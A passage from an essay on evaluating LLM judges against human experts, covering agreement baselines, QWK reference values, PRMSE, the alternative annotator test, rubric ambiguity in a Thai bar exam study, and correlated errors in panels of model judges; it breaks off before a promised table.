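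In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, a model judge and 16 practising managers scored business advice on four criteria. The average rank correlation between two managers, which measures how similarly they order the items, was 0.158. Between the judge and the mean of all 16 managers, it was 0.715. The paper concludes that the judge aligns with the panel's opinion more consistently than any single expert aligns with another. This is not quite true even on the paper's own figures, since at least one pair of managers reached 0.88. The larger problem is that the 0.158 is the agreement between two individuals, while the 0.715 is the judge's agreement with an average of 16 people. The matching human figure would come from comparing each manager with the mean of the other 15.

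In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) also compared judges with a mean. They measured how much a chatbot's responses to people in distress comfort the person (Soothe), offer another way of seeing the situation (Reframe) or agree with the person's account of who is at fault (Endorse). Two clinically trained annotators and two LLM judges scored 60 of the responses. On Endorse, the two annotators had a QWK of 0.40 with each other, while the judges had 0.63 and 0.65 with the annotators' mean. Chi and colleagues warn that these figures do not show that the judges outperformed the annotators, because averaging removes some of each annotator's individual variation.

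The warning is right, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from averaging. Finding that out requires an estimate of how well an expert, or a perfect judge, would agree with the mean.

### Why agreement between experts is not an upper limit

Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.50. If their errors are independent, half of the variance in each expert's scores comes from differences between the items and half comes from error. An item's score without that error is its expert true score, the average it would get from an unlimited number of comparable experts. A judge that gave every item its expert true score would correlate with each expert at √0.50, or about 0.71. This is higher than the correlation between the two experts because the judge's scores would contain no error.

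*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* calls agreement among humans the practical ceiling for an automated scorer. This is mistaken if it means a limit that no scorer can pass. In the 92% example, a judge that always gave the true score would be within one point of each expert on every essay and would match each expert exactly on 60% of essays, while two experts would match each other exactly on only 44%.

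Real scoring engines can also pass this test. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, studied an English test for schoolchildren that included a picture-description task. Two human raters' scores for the task correlated at 0.823. After correction for the raters' errors, the engine's scores correlated at 0.993 with the expert true score, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 with a single rater. The engine had learned from human scores for that task, so an LLM judge that has only a rubric may not do as well.

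Agreement above the baseline, however, can have more than one explanation. Four of the models that Han and colleagues tested agreed with the annotators clearly more than the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers say this could mean either that the models are more reliable or that they oversimplify complex cases. The expert true score can also be wrong. If every expert overrates confident writing, their average will too, and a judge with the same weakness will agree with them closely.

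Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, turns this reasoning into two reference values for QWK. He considers the usual case in which developers compare a model with the mean of two raters. Let $\rho_1$ be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variance in that rater's scores that comes from the true score, and let $\rho_Y$ be the reliability of the two raters' mean. The values are

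$$\text{QWK}_{\text{perfect}} \approx \sqrt{\rho_Y}, \qquad \text{QWK}_{\text{human-like}} \approx \sqrt{\rho_1 \, \rho_Y}.$$

The perfect model gives every essay its true score, and the human-like model makes errors as large as one rater's. Uto starts with the correlation between the true score and the raters' mean, which is $\sqrt{\rho_Y}$. QWK is roughly the correlation multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread and less than 1 otherwise, so a model whose scores meet that condition has a QWK about equal to its correlation.

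Averaging two raters halves the error variance, so the reliability of their mean is $\rho_Y = 2\rho_1/(1+\rho_1)$, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of one rater. If $\rho_1$ is 0.50, $\rho_Y$ is 0.67. A human-like model should then reach a QWK of about 0.58 against the mean, and a perfect model about 0.82, while the two raters reach at most 0.50 with each other.

Uto checked the formulas by simulating 1,000 essays scored from 0 to 10, and repeated the simulation 100 times at each of five levels of rater error. The table includes four of these levels.

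| Standard deviation of rater error | QWK of two raters | Human-like value | Estimated limit | QWK of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.901 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.806 | 0.797 |

When raters are careful, all the values are close together, so the choice between them hardly matters. But with the noisiest raters, a developer could claim that a model with a QWK of 0.56 had beaten human agreement, even though it was only as accurate as one rater and far from the limit.

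The same formulas can be applied to the emotional-support results. The table gives an estimate of how closely a third annotator of the same quality would have agreed with the mean of the two annotators' scores, using the QWK between those two as the reliability of a single annotator.

| Behaviour | Two annotators | Third annotator against the mean (estimate) | Qwen 3.8 Max against the mean | Claude Sonnet 5 against the mean |
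|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

On Reframe, Qwen's 0.71 is higher than the annotators' 0.69 but lower than another annotator would probably have reached. On Soothe, the adjustment puts both judges further behind. On Endorse, both remain ahead after the adjustment, but the 95% confidence interval for the annotators' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true value were 0.64, a third annotator would be expected to reach 0.71, more than either judge, so 60 responses are too few to show whether the judges do better than a third annotator would.

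For the 16 managers, the same approach predicts that a typical manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the others, and that a perfect judge would reach about 0.87. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes ordinary correlations, while the study reports rank correlations on only 40 observations. Still, averaging explains a rise from 0.16 to 0.34, but not the rest of the rise to 0.715. The judge's ordering of the advice was probably closer to the panel's overall ordering than a typical manager's was.

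The judge's scores were much too low, however, averaging 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the managers' averaged 4.58. On how well the advice respected its constraints, the rank correlation was 0.898, but the judge averaged 3.20 and the managers 4.66. Given the managers' overall mean, a judge that answered 4 every time would have been within one point of the panel on at least 32 of the 40 observations (80%), compared with 57.5% for the actual judge.

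### Thresholds for agreement and bias

Evaluators of automated scoring have stricter tests that can detect such problems. The best-known set comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012). As Casabianca and colleagues summarise it, an engine should meet three conditions:

1. The QWK or correlation between the engine and human scores is at least 0.70.
2. The engine's QWK with a human is less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. Testing specialists call this drop degradation.
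3. The standardised mean difference, or SMD, is less than 0.15. This is the signed bias divided by the standard deviation of the human scores (or of both sets pooled).

The threshold is 0.70 because squaring a correlation of that size gives about 0.5, which means that the engine accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores. The limit on degradation compares the engine's agreement with human raters to the agreement between experts. The limit on the standardized mean difference (SMD) rules out an engine that consistently scores higher or lower than the human raters.

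If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the judge that inflates 40% of essays has a QWK of about 0.74 with an expert. Two experts have the same QWK with each other, so the judge shows no degradation. But its SMD is 0.4/1.25 = 0.32, more than twice the limit, so it fails. The judge of business advice would fail by much more. The experts' scores in that case had a mean of 4.58 on a scale of 1 to 5, so their standard deviation was at most about 1.23, and the judge's scores were at least 0.85 standard deviations too low.

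An accurate judge can also fail the 0.70 requirement if the human ratings are unreliable. If two experts reach only 0.40 with each other, as the annotators did on Endorse, even a judge that always gave the expert true score would reach only about 0.63 with either of them. The problem would then be the ratings, and collecting more of them per item would be a better remedy than changing the judge.

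### PRMSE

Proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE, deals with this problem by estimating how well the judge predicts the expert true score. The true score is never observed, but its statistics can be estimated from a set of items that two or more experts have scored. Casabianca and colleagues give the formula

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\operatorname{var}(T)},$$

where $M$ is the judge's score, $T$ is the expert true score and $E$ means the average over items. A perfect judge gets 1. A judge that gives every item the overall mean gets 0, and a judge that does worse than that gets a negative value.

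The ten essays from the first section show the steps, although a real estimate needs far more:

1. Estimate the error in one expert's scores. The squared gaps between experts A and B average 0.6. Both experts contribute to the gap, so each has an error variance of 0.3.
2. Estimate the judge's error. Its squared gap averages 0.9 with either expert. Subtracting the expert's own error leaves 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.
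3. Estimate the variance of the true scores. The experts' scores have an average variance of 1.73, and removing the error leaves 1.43.
4. Put these into the formula: 1 − 0.6/1.43 = 0.58.

An expert's score has a mean squared error of 0.3, so its proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 − 0.3/1.43 = 0.79. The judge and the experts all had 90% adjacent agreement with one another, but by this estimate the judge's squared error is twice an expert's.

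PRMSE still doesn't separate every good judge from every bad one. The judge that inflates 40% of essays has a squared error of 0.4, exactly the same as an expert in that example, so the two have the same PRMSE. What distinguishes them is how the error arises. Casabianca and colleagues split the measure into three parts:

$$\text{PRMSE} = \rho^2 - \rho^2(1-\gamma)^2 - \delta^2.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's score and the true score, and $\delta$ is the judge's bias divided by the standard deviation of the true scores. The term $\gamma$ compares the spread of the judge's scores with the spread that would make its predictions most accurate, and equals 1 when they match. With the same standard deviation of 1.25 as before, the inflating judge has a PRMSE of 0.66, and its bias lowers PRMSE by 0.14. Subtracting 0.4 from all of its scores would raise PRMSE to 0.79. An expert's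 PRMSE is also 0.66, but subtracting a constant would not remove an expert's errors because they are scattered in both directions.

PRMSE can lead to a very different conclusion from the older statistics. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a PRMSE of only 0.25, even though its QWK of 0.86 and SMD of 0.01 would normally support using the engine. They conclude that rules of thumb for the other statistics do not apply to PRMSE. Differences in the data used for each statistic may partly explain this example. If all the statistics came from the same unrounded scores, QWK could not exceed about 0.83 with a PRMSE that low, so the two figures probably come from different sets of responses or from scores with different rounding.

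The main practical difficulty with PRMSE is that it depends on items with at least two human scores. In the data that Casabianca and colleagues analysed, only 568 of 11,532 test takers had them. The measure also had no accepted pass mark when they wrote, because researchers knew little about how a given PRMSE affects candidates' final scores.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed the alt-test (*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) because the usual statistics, such as an F1 score of 0.6, come with no rule for deciding whether a model is good enough to replace an expert. The test needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets tested.

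For numerical scores, Fan and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Set one expert aside and compute the mean of the others' scores for each item.
2. Record whether the judge or the excluded expert came closer to that mean. A win for the judge counts as −1 and a win for the expert as +1.
3. Test whether the average of these values is significantly below a tolerance, ε. If ε is zero, the judge has to win more often than the expert. A positive ε lets the judge pass even if it does slightly worse, in recognition of its lower cost.
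4. Repeat the comparison with each of the other experts set aside, and correct the significance tests for the number of comparisons.
5. Compute the winning rate, ω, which is the share of experts that the judge beat. It passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Unlike the comparison in the management study, this one treats the judge and the human expert alike, since both are scored against the mean of the same other experts. It also compares the judge with each expert separately, so one unusually poor expert cannot decide the result alone.

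The judge in this case used the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. With ε set to zero, it won against the three lawyers on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, respectively. All three results were significant, so ω was 1.00. Fan and colleagues conclude that the judge is a statistically justified replacement for the experts on these open questions.

The result is good evidence that the judge's scores were closer to the other lawyers' average than a third lawyer's scores were. It is weaker evidence that the scores were correct, because the test's only standard is the lawyers' own scores. Counting how often the judge was closer also leaves out the size and direction of the gaps. A judge could be slightly closer than the third lawyer on most answers and far off on the rest, or could score slightly too high throughout.

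The tolerance ε can let an overly generous judge pass, such as the one that inflates the scores of 40% of essays. With the three experts from the 92% example, this judge is closer than the excluded expert to the mean of the other two on 20.5% of essays, the excluded expert is closer on another 20.5%, and they tie on the rest. The judge would pass only by luck if ε were zero, but with any positive ε and enough essays it would pass, even though its scores are 0.4 points too high on average.

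### Noisy experts make the tests easier

Parity and the alt-test both compare the judge with the experts who take part, so a judge's result can improve because those experts are less accurate. Suppose the experts in the example become less careful. Each now gives the true score with probability 0.4, a score one point too high with probability 0.3, and a score one point too low with probability 0.3. Two experts are two points apart on 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 18% of essays, so their adjacent agreement falls from 92% to 82%. The inflating judge is two points from an expert on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of essays, so its adjacent agreement with an expert falls only to 88%.

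The judge has not changed, but it now beats the expert baseline by six percentage points instead of matching it. In the alt-test, the judge is now closer to the other experts' mean on 29.5% of essays, and the excluded expert is closer on 17.9%. With enough essays, the judge would pass even with ε set to zero. Its true PRMSE would stay the same because the calculation subtracts the experts' errors before assessing the judge, but the estimate would be less precise.

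If the experts' scores are noisy enough, a judge can pass without reading the work. Suppose a judge gives every item the experts' overall average score. Its distance from the other experts' mean depends on how much the items differ, while the excluded expert's distance depends on the size of that expert's errors. If the scores are normally distributed and the errors are independent, the constant judge comes closer than the excluded expert on more than half of the items whenever two experts correlate at less than 0.50. On Endorse, where the two annotators had a QWK of 0.40, such a judge might therefore beat a clinically trained annotator, even though its PRMSE would be zero.

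The three lawyers were more consistent than that in one respect, with an average correlation of 0.70. Their much lower QWK of 0.49 suggests that some of them marked more harshly than others or used more of the scale. Those differences also move an excluded lawyer's scores further from the other two lawyers' scores, which makes that lawyer easier to beat. They probably don't fully explain wins on 68% to 74% of the answers. An evaluator who has the lawyers' scores can easily check this by running the same alt-test on a judge that gives every answer their average score and counting how many of the 50 answers it wins.

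## When experts disagree because the rubric allows two readings

The comparisons so far have treated differences between experts as random error, but some disagreements do not average out. If a rubric leaves open how many points to deduct from a correct answer with a missing step, one expert may consistently mark such answers strictly and another generously, and both can defend their scores. Adding more experts then only gives a better estimate of how many hold each view.

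Suppose half of a large pool of experts give an essay a 2 and the other half give it a 6. Their mean is 4, a score that none of them gave. A judge that answers 4 is two points away from every expert but matches the mean exactly. It also matches the expert true score, which is an average, so its score would count as perfect under PRMSE.

Suppose 10 essays out of 100 split the experts in this way, and that on the other 90 all raters, including the judge, are within one point of each other. On the 10 split essays, two experts picked at random share a reading half of the time, so their adjacent agreement across all 100 is 90% + 5% = 95%.

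| Rater | Adjacent agreement with one expert | Adjacent agreement with the experts' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 95% | 90% |
| Judge that gives the split essays a 4 | 90% | 100% |
| Judge that gives them a 2 | 95% | 90% |
| Judge that gives them a 6 | 95% | 90% |

The judge that answers 2 and the judge that answers 6 both have the same figures as an expert, although they would give the same ten students opposite results. The judge that answers 4 looks slightly worse than an expert in one column and better than any expert in the other. Neither reading of the rubric supports a 4, although it has some merit if examiners are allocated by lot, because it is the score a student could expect on average. Every figure in the table is 90% or more because of the 90 easy essays.

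### Fifteen answers from a Thai bar examination

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found such a split in a mock bar examination. Forty-two Thai law students and legal practitioners and eight language models each answered three essay questions on partnership and company law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the answers from 0 to 10, without knowing that any came from a model. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question. All three examiners independently marked five candidates' answers to every question, so 15 answers had three expert scores each.

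The researchers then had 26 LLM judges score the same 15 answers. Judges and examiners worked from the same four documents: the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

Under the regulation, the score depends on both whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. If the final answer is correct, unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1 point, somewhat acceptable reasoning 2 to 5, acceptable reasoning 5 to 6, good reasoning 7 to 8 and very good reasoning 9 to 10. Three candidates reached the correct result on the second question without naming Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, a good-faith exception that is decisive in the reference answer. The regulation does not specify how much that omission should lower the score.

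| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

On the first of these answers, examiner A gave minimal credit because the citation was missing. B and C gave credit because the analysis applied the substance of the exception, even though it didn't name it. All three agreed that the final answer was correct. The conventional pass mark for the three questions together is 15 out of 30, so a difference of six or seven points on one of them could easily decide whether a candidate passes.

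General severity does not explain A's scores. On the other 12 answers A was stricter by less than a point on average, scoring 5.50 compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C. On the three contested answers the difference was more than five points, always in the same direction. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha for the three examiners was 0.36 over all 15 answers and 0.73 without the contested three. For the three judges in the table it was 0.77 and 0.79.

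The abstract describes all five answers to the second question as contested and reports universal agreement on the other ten. In the individual scores, however, only three answers show the split over the citation. The examiners also differed elsewhere, giving one of the remaining 12 answers a 0 (A), a 4 (B) and a 3 (C).

The study does not report adjacent agreement, but it can be calculated from the published scores. Each row shows the average over the three possible pairs, as in the fair comparison described earlier.

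| Pair | Three contested answers | Other 12 answers | All 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two examiners | 33% | 75% | 67% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus and an examiner | 44% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and an examiner | 33% | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro and an examiner | 44% | 67% | 62% |

Claude comes within one point of an examiner in 30 of 45 comparisons, exactly as often as two examiners come within one point of each other, which would usually count as reaching the expert baseline. The pooled figure does not show how the models did on the contested answers, where neither Claude nor the other two models ever came within three points of examiner A.

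### Where the 26 judges fell

Akarajaradwong and colleagues classified each judge by its average score on the three contested answers. Twenty-two judges averaged 5 or more, which they count as agreement with B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33. They conclude that no judge reproduced A's reading.

The direction of this result is clear, but the classification overstates agreement with the majority. B and C gave scores from 6 to 8, and only 16 of the 22 judges had averages in that range. On the first contested answer, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all rated the reasoning "acceptable", which falls between A's "unusable" and B and C's "good". All three identified the omission, since each named Section 1023/1 in its written justification, but they applied a reading that none of the examiners held.

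Averages are also misleading for some judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.83, which looks like a middle position, but every score it gave the 15 answers was either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Nano gave the contested answers 5.5, 1 and 0.5, so it agreed with A on two of the three. A more accurate summary is that no judge applied the strict reading consistently.

How well a model did on the exam made no visible difference to how it graded the contested answers. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 on the exam and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but as judges they averaged 6.0 and 6.5 on those answers.

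Choosing a judge by its agreement with a panel of experts works against the minority reading. Two of the three examiners were generous, so a judge that scored like A would agree less with the panel and would probably lose to one that scored like the majority. The alt-test has a related problem, because it compares the judge and each expert in turn with the mean of the other experts. The examiners disagreed so widely on the answer they scored 1, 7 and 8 that Claude's compromise score of 5.5 is closer to the mean of any two of them than the third examiner's score is.

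Three examiners are too few to show how common each reading is. A was outnumbered two to one, but half of all Thai examiners might share A's view. The split also comes from just three answers to one question, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The researchers did not let the examiners calibrate their marking beforehand because they wanted to measure differences of interpretation. A programme that trains its examiners together might have decided how to treat the missing citation before anyone marked a paper.

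### Letting raters mark every acceptable score

Most validation studies ask each rater for a single score, which makes it hard to distinguish a split like this from carelessness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, address this by changing what raters are asked. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater may consider more than one rating reasonable or correct. A precursor, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), distinguishes two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what its author meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. The Thai regulation is vague because it does not define "unusable" or "good" reasoning.

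Under forced choice, a rater must select one option. Under the alternative, response-set elicitation, the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), relates the two with a short equation for each item:

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters who, on careful reflection, would endorse each possible set of ratings. The matrix $E$ describes how lapses of attention change the sets that raters report. $F$ describes how raters pick one rating from a set when they have to choose, and $O$ is the resulting distribution of single ratings.

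An evaluator who collects only single ratings sees $O$ and cannot infer the experts' response sets from it without further information. Suppose half the experts pass an essay and half fail it. Half may be convinced that it should pass and the other half that it should fail, or every expert may think either result is reasonable and pick one at random. The single ratings are the same in both cases, but the evaluator could distinguish them by collecting response sets.

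The way raters resolve such cases can also change which judge looks best. Suppose there are 100 answers, 60 of them clear. On the other 40, every expert considers both pass and fail reasonable, but 80% choose "pass" when they can give only one rating. Judge X makes six mistakes on the clear answers and passes the other 40. Judge Y makes no mistakes on the clear answers and fails the other 40.

| Judge | Matches the experts' majority choice | Gives a rating the experts accept |
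|---|---|---|
| X | 94% | 94% |
| Y | 60% | 100% |

An evaluator who had to choose between X and Y would select X, although only X gives ratings that the experts consider wrong. If the programme wants to give candidates the benefit of the doubt, Y is still unsuitable, but the rubric should include that rule. Otherwise, the evaluator is rewarding X for sharing a habit that nobody wrote down.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. That is the largest difference they report, so the typical difference may be much smaller.

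Response sets accept only the scores an expert marks as defensible, so they are not lenient in the way a one-point margin is. An expert who considers both 1 and 7 defensible for a Thai essay can mark those two scores and leave out 4. A one-point margin around the same scores would also accept 0, 2, 6 and 8, which the expert may consider unjustified. Response sets become lenient only if raters mark too many scores, since every judge counts as correct when a rater accepts every score.

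The method is harder to apply to a long scale. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate it with tasks that have two or three options, such as yes and no. A 6-point scale has 63 possible sets of acceptable scores, so a handful of experts per essay could not show how common each set is. Even so, a few response sets would have helped in the Thai study. If B had marked both 1 and 7 as acceptable, that would have been evidence that the regulation left this point open. If A had marked only 1 and B only 7, the evaluator would have known to test each judge against each reading separately.

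### Agreement after discussion

Some studies remove such disagreements by having the raters discuss them. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Senior doctors used 5-point scales to rate answers from five language models and from local clinicians on 11 criteria, including omission of important information, likelihood of harm and potential for demographic bias.

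Two doctors rated the answers to a question separately, then met to discuss any scores more than one point apart. If they could not resolve a disagreement, the researchers removed the question, which reduced the data from 524 questions to 506. Rutunda and colleagues call the two sets of scores independent, but they are not, because the doctors could revise their scores after seeing each other's. The doctors' adjacent agreement is 100% by design, since every remaining pair of scores is within one point. This did little harm to the study's comparison of models' and clinicians' answers, but the figure would be meaningless as an expert baseline for an LLM judge.

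The ten essays from the first section show the effect. Experts A and B were more than one point apart only on essay 8, which A gave a 4 and B gave a 2. If they discuss it and B raises the score to 3, their adjacent agreement rises from 90% to 100% and their QWK from 0.83 to 0.91. The judge's adjacent agreement with each of them stays at 90%. The judge matched the expert baseline before the discussion and falls ten percentage points short of it afterward, although its scores are the same. Dropping essay 8 instead would also raise the experts' adjacent agreement to 100%, while the judge's would fall to 89%.

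Any baseline computed after raters discuss their disagreements is inflated, because they have looked again at the items on which they disagreed, aiming to disagree less, while the judge has had no such opportunity. Discussion therefore makes it harder for the judge to reach parity, whereas noise in the experts' ratings makes it easier. Discussion may well improve the scores, for example if one doctor points out a dangerous omission that the other missed, but the improved scores cannot be used to measure how often two doctors agree when they work alone.

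Rubrics that allow two readings matter for a related study in npj Digital Medicine, which compared LLM judges with clinicians in Rwanda on 524 query-response pairs and 11 criteria. The best judge matched the clinicians on only four criteria, and no judge matched them on demographic bias. Some judges were too critical and others too lenient, and the judges did worse on Kinyarwanda text than on English.

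Both counts match those of Rutunda and colleagues, so the clinicians' ratings probably come from the same exercise. The number 524 is the sample size before exclusions, which suggests that the judge study kept the 18 unresolved pairs. It is still unclear whether the ratings were recorded before or after the doctors' discussions. Four criteria out of 11 is a fair result if they were recorded before. If they were recorded afterward, the baseline was too high, and the judges may have deserved to be credited with parity on more criteria. An inflated baseline would be a less convincing explanation for the result on demographic bias, where the judges missed problems that local doctors had spotted.

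Evaluators can avoid the uncertainty by keeping the original scores and computing the baseline from them. They can also hold the discussion before marking, using different items. If the Thai examiners had first agreed on a rule for missing citations and then marked separately, any rise in their agreement would have been genuine. For a fair comparison, the LLM judges would have needed the same rule in their instructions.

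## What a panel of models adds and what it hides

Evaluators often prefer a panel of models to a single one because, if raters make different mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel. Examination boards once hired two readers per essay for the same reason. Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of LLM judges called PoLL in 2024, and *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) lists it among the methods for making such judges more reliable. How much a panel helps depends on how different its members' mistakes are. Averaging the 26 judges in the Thai bar study would not have recovered examiner A's strict reading, because almost all of them leaned toward leniency.

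### Ways of combining the scores

Most panels report the mean of their members' scores. Others report the median (the middle score) or the score that most members chose. The law-exam judge described earlier took the lowest of three models' scores. An evaluator with enough expert scores can also fit a separate weight for each judge.

The choice of rule greatly affects adjacent agreement. Suppose each of three judges gives an essay its expert true score with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives a score two points too high or too low, with equal probability. Their errors are independent, and no essay is near the ends of the scale.

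| Score used | Exact | Adjacent | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 60% | 1.60 |
| Median of three | 79% | 79% | 0.83 |
| Mean of three, rounded | 36% | 98% | 0.69 |

A majority vote gives the same score as the median, except on the 14% of essays where all three judges give different scores and there is no majority.

The mean is wrong on 64% of essays, more often than a single judge, yet its adjacent agreement is 98%. If one judge is two points too high and the other two are right, the mean is 0.67 points too high and rounds to a one-point error. Averaging replaces two-point errors with more frequent one-point errors, which still count as adjacent agreement. The squared error does fall, so the mean is sensible when large errors do the most harm, but the rise in adjacent agreement from 60% to 98% makes the improvement look much bigger than it is.

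Averaging also narrows the spread of scores. If $k$ judges' scores have the same variance and correlate at $r$, the standard deviation of their mean is $\sqrt{r + (1-r)/k}$ times that of one judge. For three judges whose scores correlate at 0.65, the spread shrinks by 12%. Part of this reduction removes random error, which is an improvement. The rest is central compression, which raises adjacent agreement by itself. For example, both experts gave Essay 7 in the first section a 1. If one judge gives it a 1 and two others give it a 3, the mean rounds to 2 and counts as adjacent, although one judge matched the experts.

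Fitted weights can give the more accurate judges more influence, and adding a constant can remove the judges' average bias. Fitted weights also tend to compress the scores, as other models fitted to experts' scores do. The weights partly fit chance features of the essays used to choose them, so the evaluator has to test them on other essays.

Some evaluations of panels also use a wider tolerance. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which presents a system for writing reports on rare diseases, counts its judges as agreeing with a clinician if their scores on a 10-point scale differ by at most two points. Unrelated scores spread evenly over the scale would agree by this standard 44% of the time, compared with 28% for a one-point tolerance. The evaluation also includes QWK and an intraclass correlation, which do not depend on the tolerance.

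### Why five judges can be worth one and a half

Let a judge's error be its score minus the expert true score. Suppose each of $k$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges correlate at $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the panel's mean error:

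$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the judges' errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and five judges cut the variance to a fifth. If $\rho$ is 0.6, they cut it only to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of its original value, about the same reduction as 1/0.68 ≈ 1.5 independent judges would give. In general, the effective number of judges is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$.

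| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 14 | 14 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding nine more judges to a panel of five improves it by almost nothing. Replacing some of the five with judges that make different mistakes would help more.

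The formula gives only the variance of the panel's error. If the judges are $b$ points too generous on average, the panel's mean squared error is that variance plus $b^2$, and adding judges with the same bias does not reduce $b^2$.

A weak member can make a panel worse than its best judge. Suppose two judges' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 points and correlate at 0.6. A simple average of their scores has an error variance of 1.26, compared with 1 for the better judge alone. The best weights, about 0.93 for the better judge and 0.07 for the other, give an error variance less than 1% below the better judge's.

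### How often different companies' models make the same mistake

Two medical papers allow a rough estimate of $\rho$. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used a jury of models to compare ten models' diagnoses of patients at a public hospital in South Africa. The jury consisted of three of the ten: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Each scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 on four criteria, using a reference diagnosis from a panel of two specialists, and the jury's score was the mean of the three. (The median had no clear advantage because the three agreed so closely.)

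In a companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) counted severe errors in the judges' safety scores. A judge made a severe error when the specialists scored a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and the judge scored it at least three points higher. The published rates imply that the specialists scored 95 diagnoses this low. Opus made five severe errors, Gemini seven and o3 three.

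These 15 errors fell on only eight diagnoses, and on five of those at least two models made the same mistake. If the models' errors had been independent, two or more models would have erred together on fewer than one of the 95 diagnoses, on average. The counts imply an average correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The mean of the three still produced four severe errors, one more than o3 did alone.

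An estimate from eight diagnoses is very rough, and some of the "errors" may not be the models' fault. In one case, the specialists marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list. In another, they considered the patient's age, which the researchers had not given to the jury. Adding judges from more companies would not have helped there, because they would have received the same prompt.

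Correlations between the jury members' scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.76, but these figures do not estimate $\rho$. Two judges with independent errors will still have correlated scores if both can tell good diagnoses from bad ones.

The models that made the diagnoses also tended to fail on the same patients. Bassett and colleagues found that any two diagnosing models' scores typically correlated at about 0.59 across the 300 cases, with stronger correlations among models from the same company. Hard cases and mistakes in the reference diagnoses would produce some of this correlation, so it is only indirect evidence of shared weaknesses. The pattern suggests that choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

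### A jury compared with a second panel of doctors

Despite its correlated errors, the jury followed the specialists' scores better than other doctors did. A separate set of specialists, the re-score panel, scored 30 of the diagnoses again. The table compares the re-score panel and the jury with the primary panels, whose scores serve as the standard.

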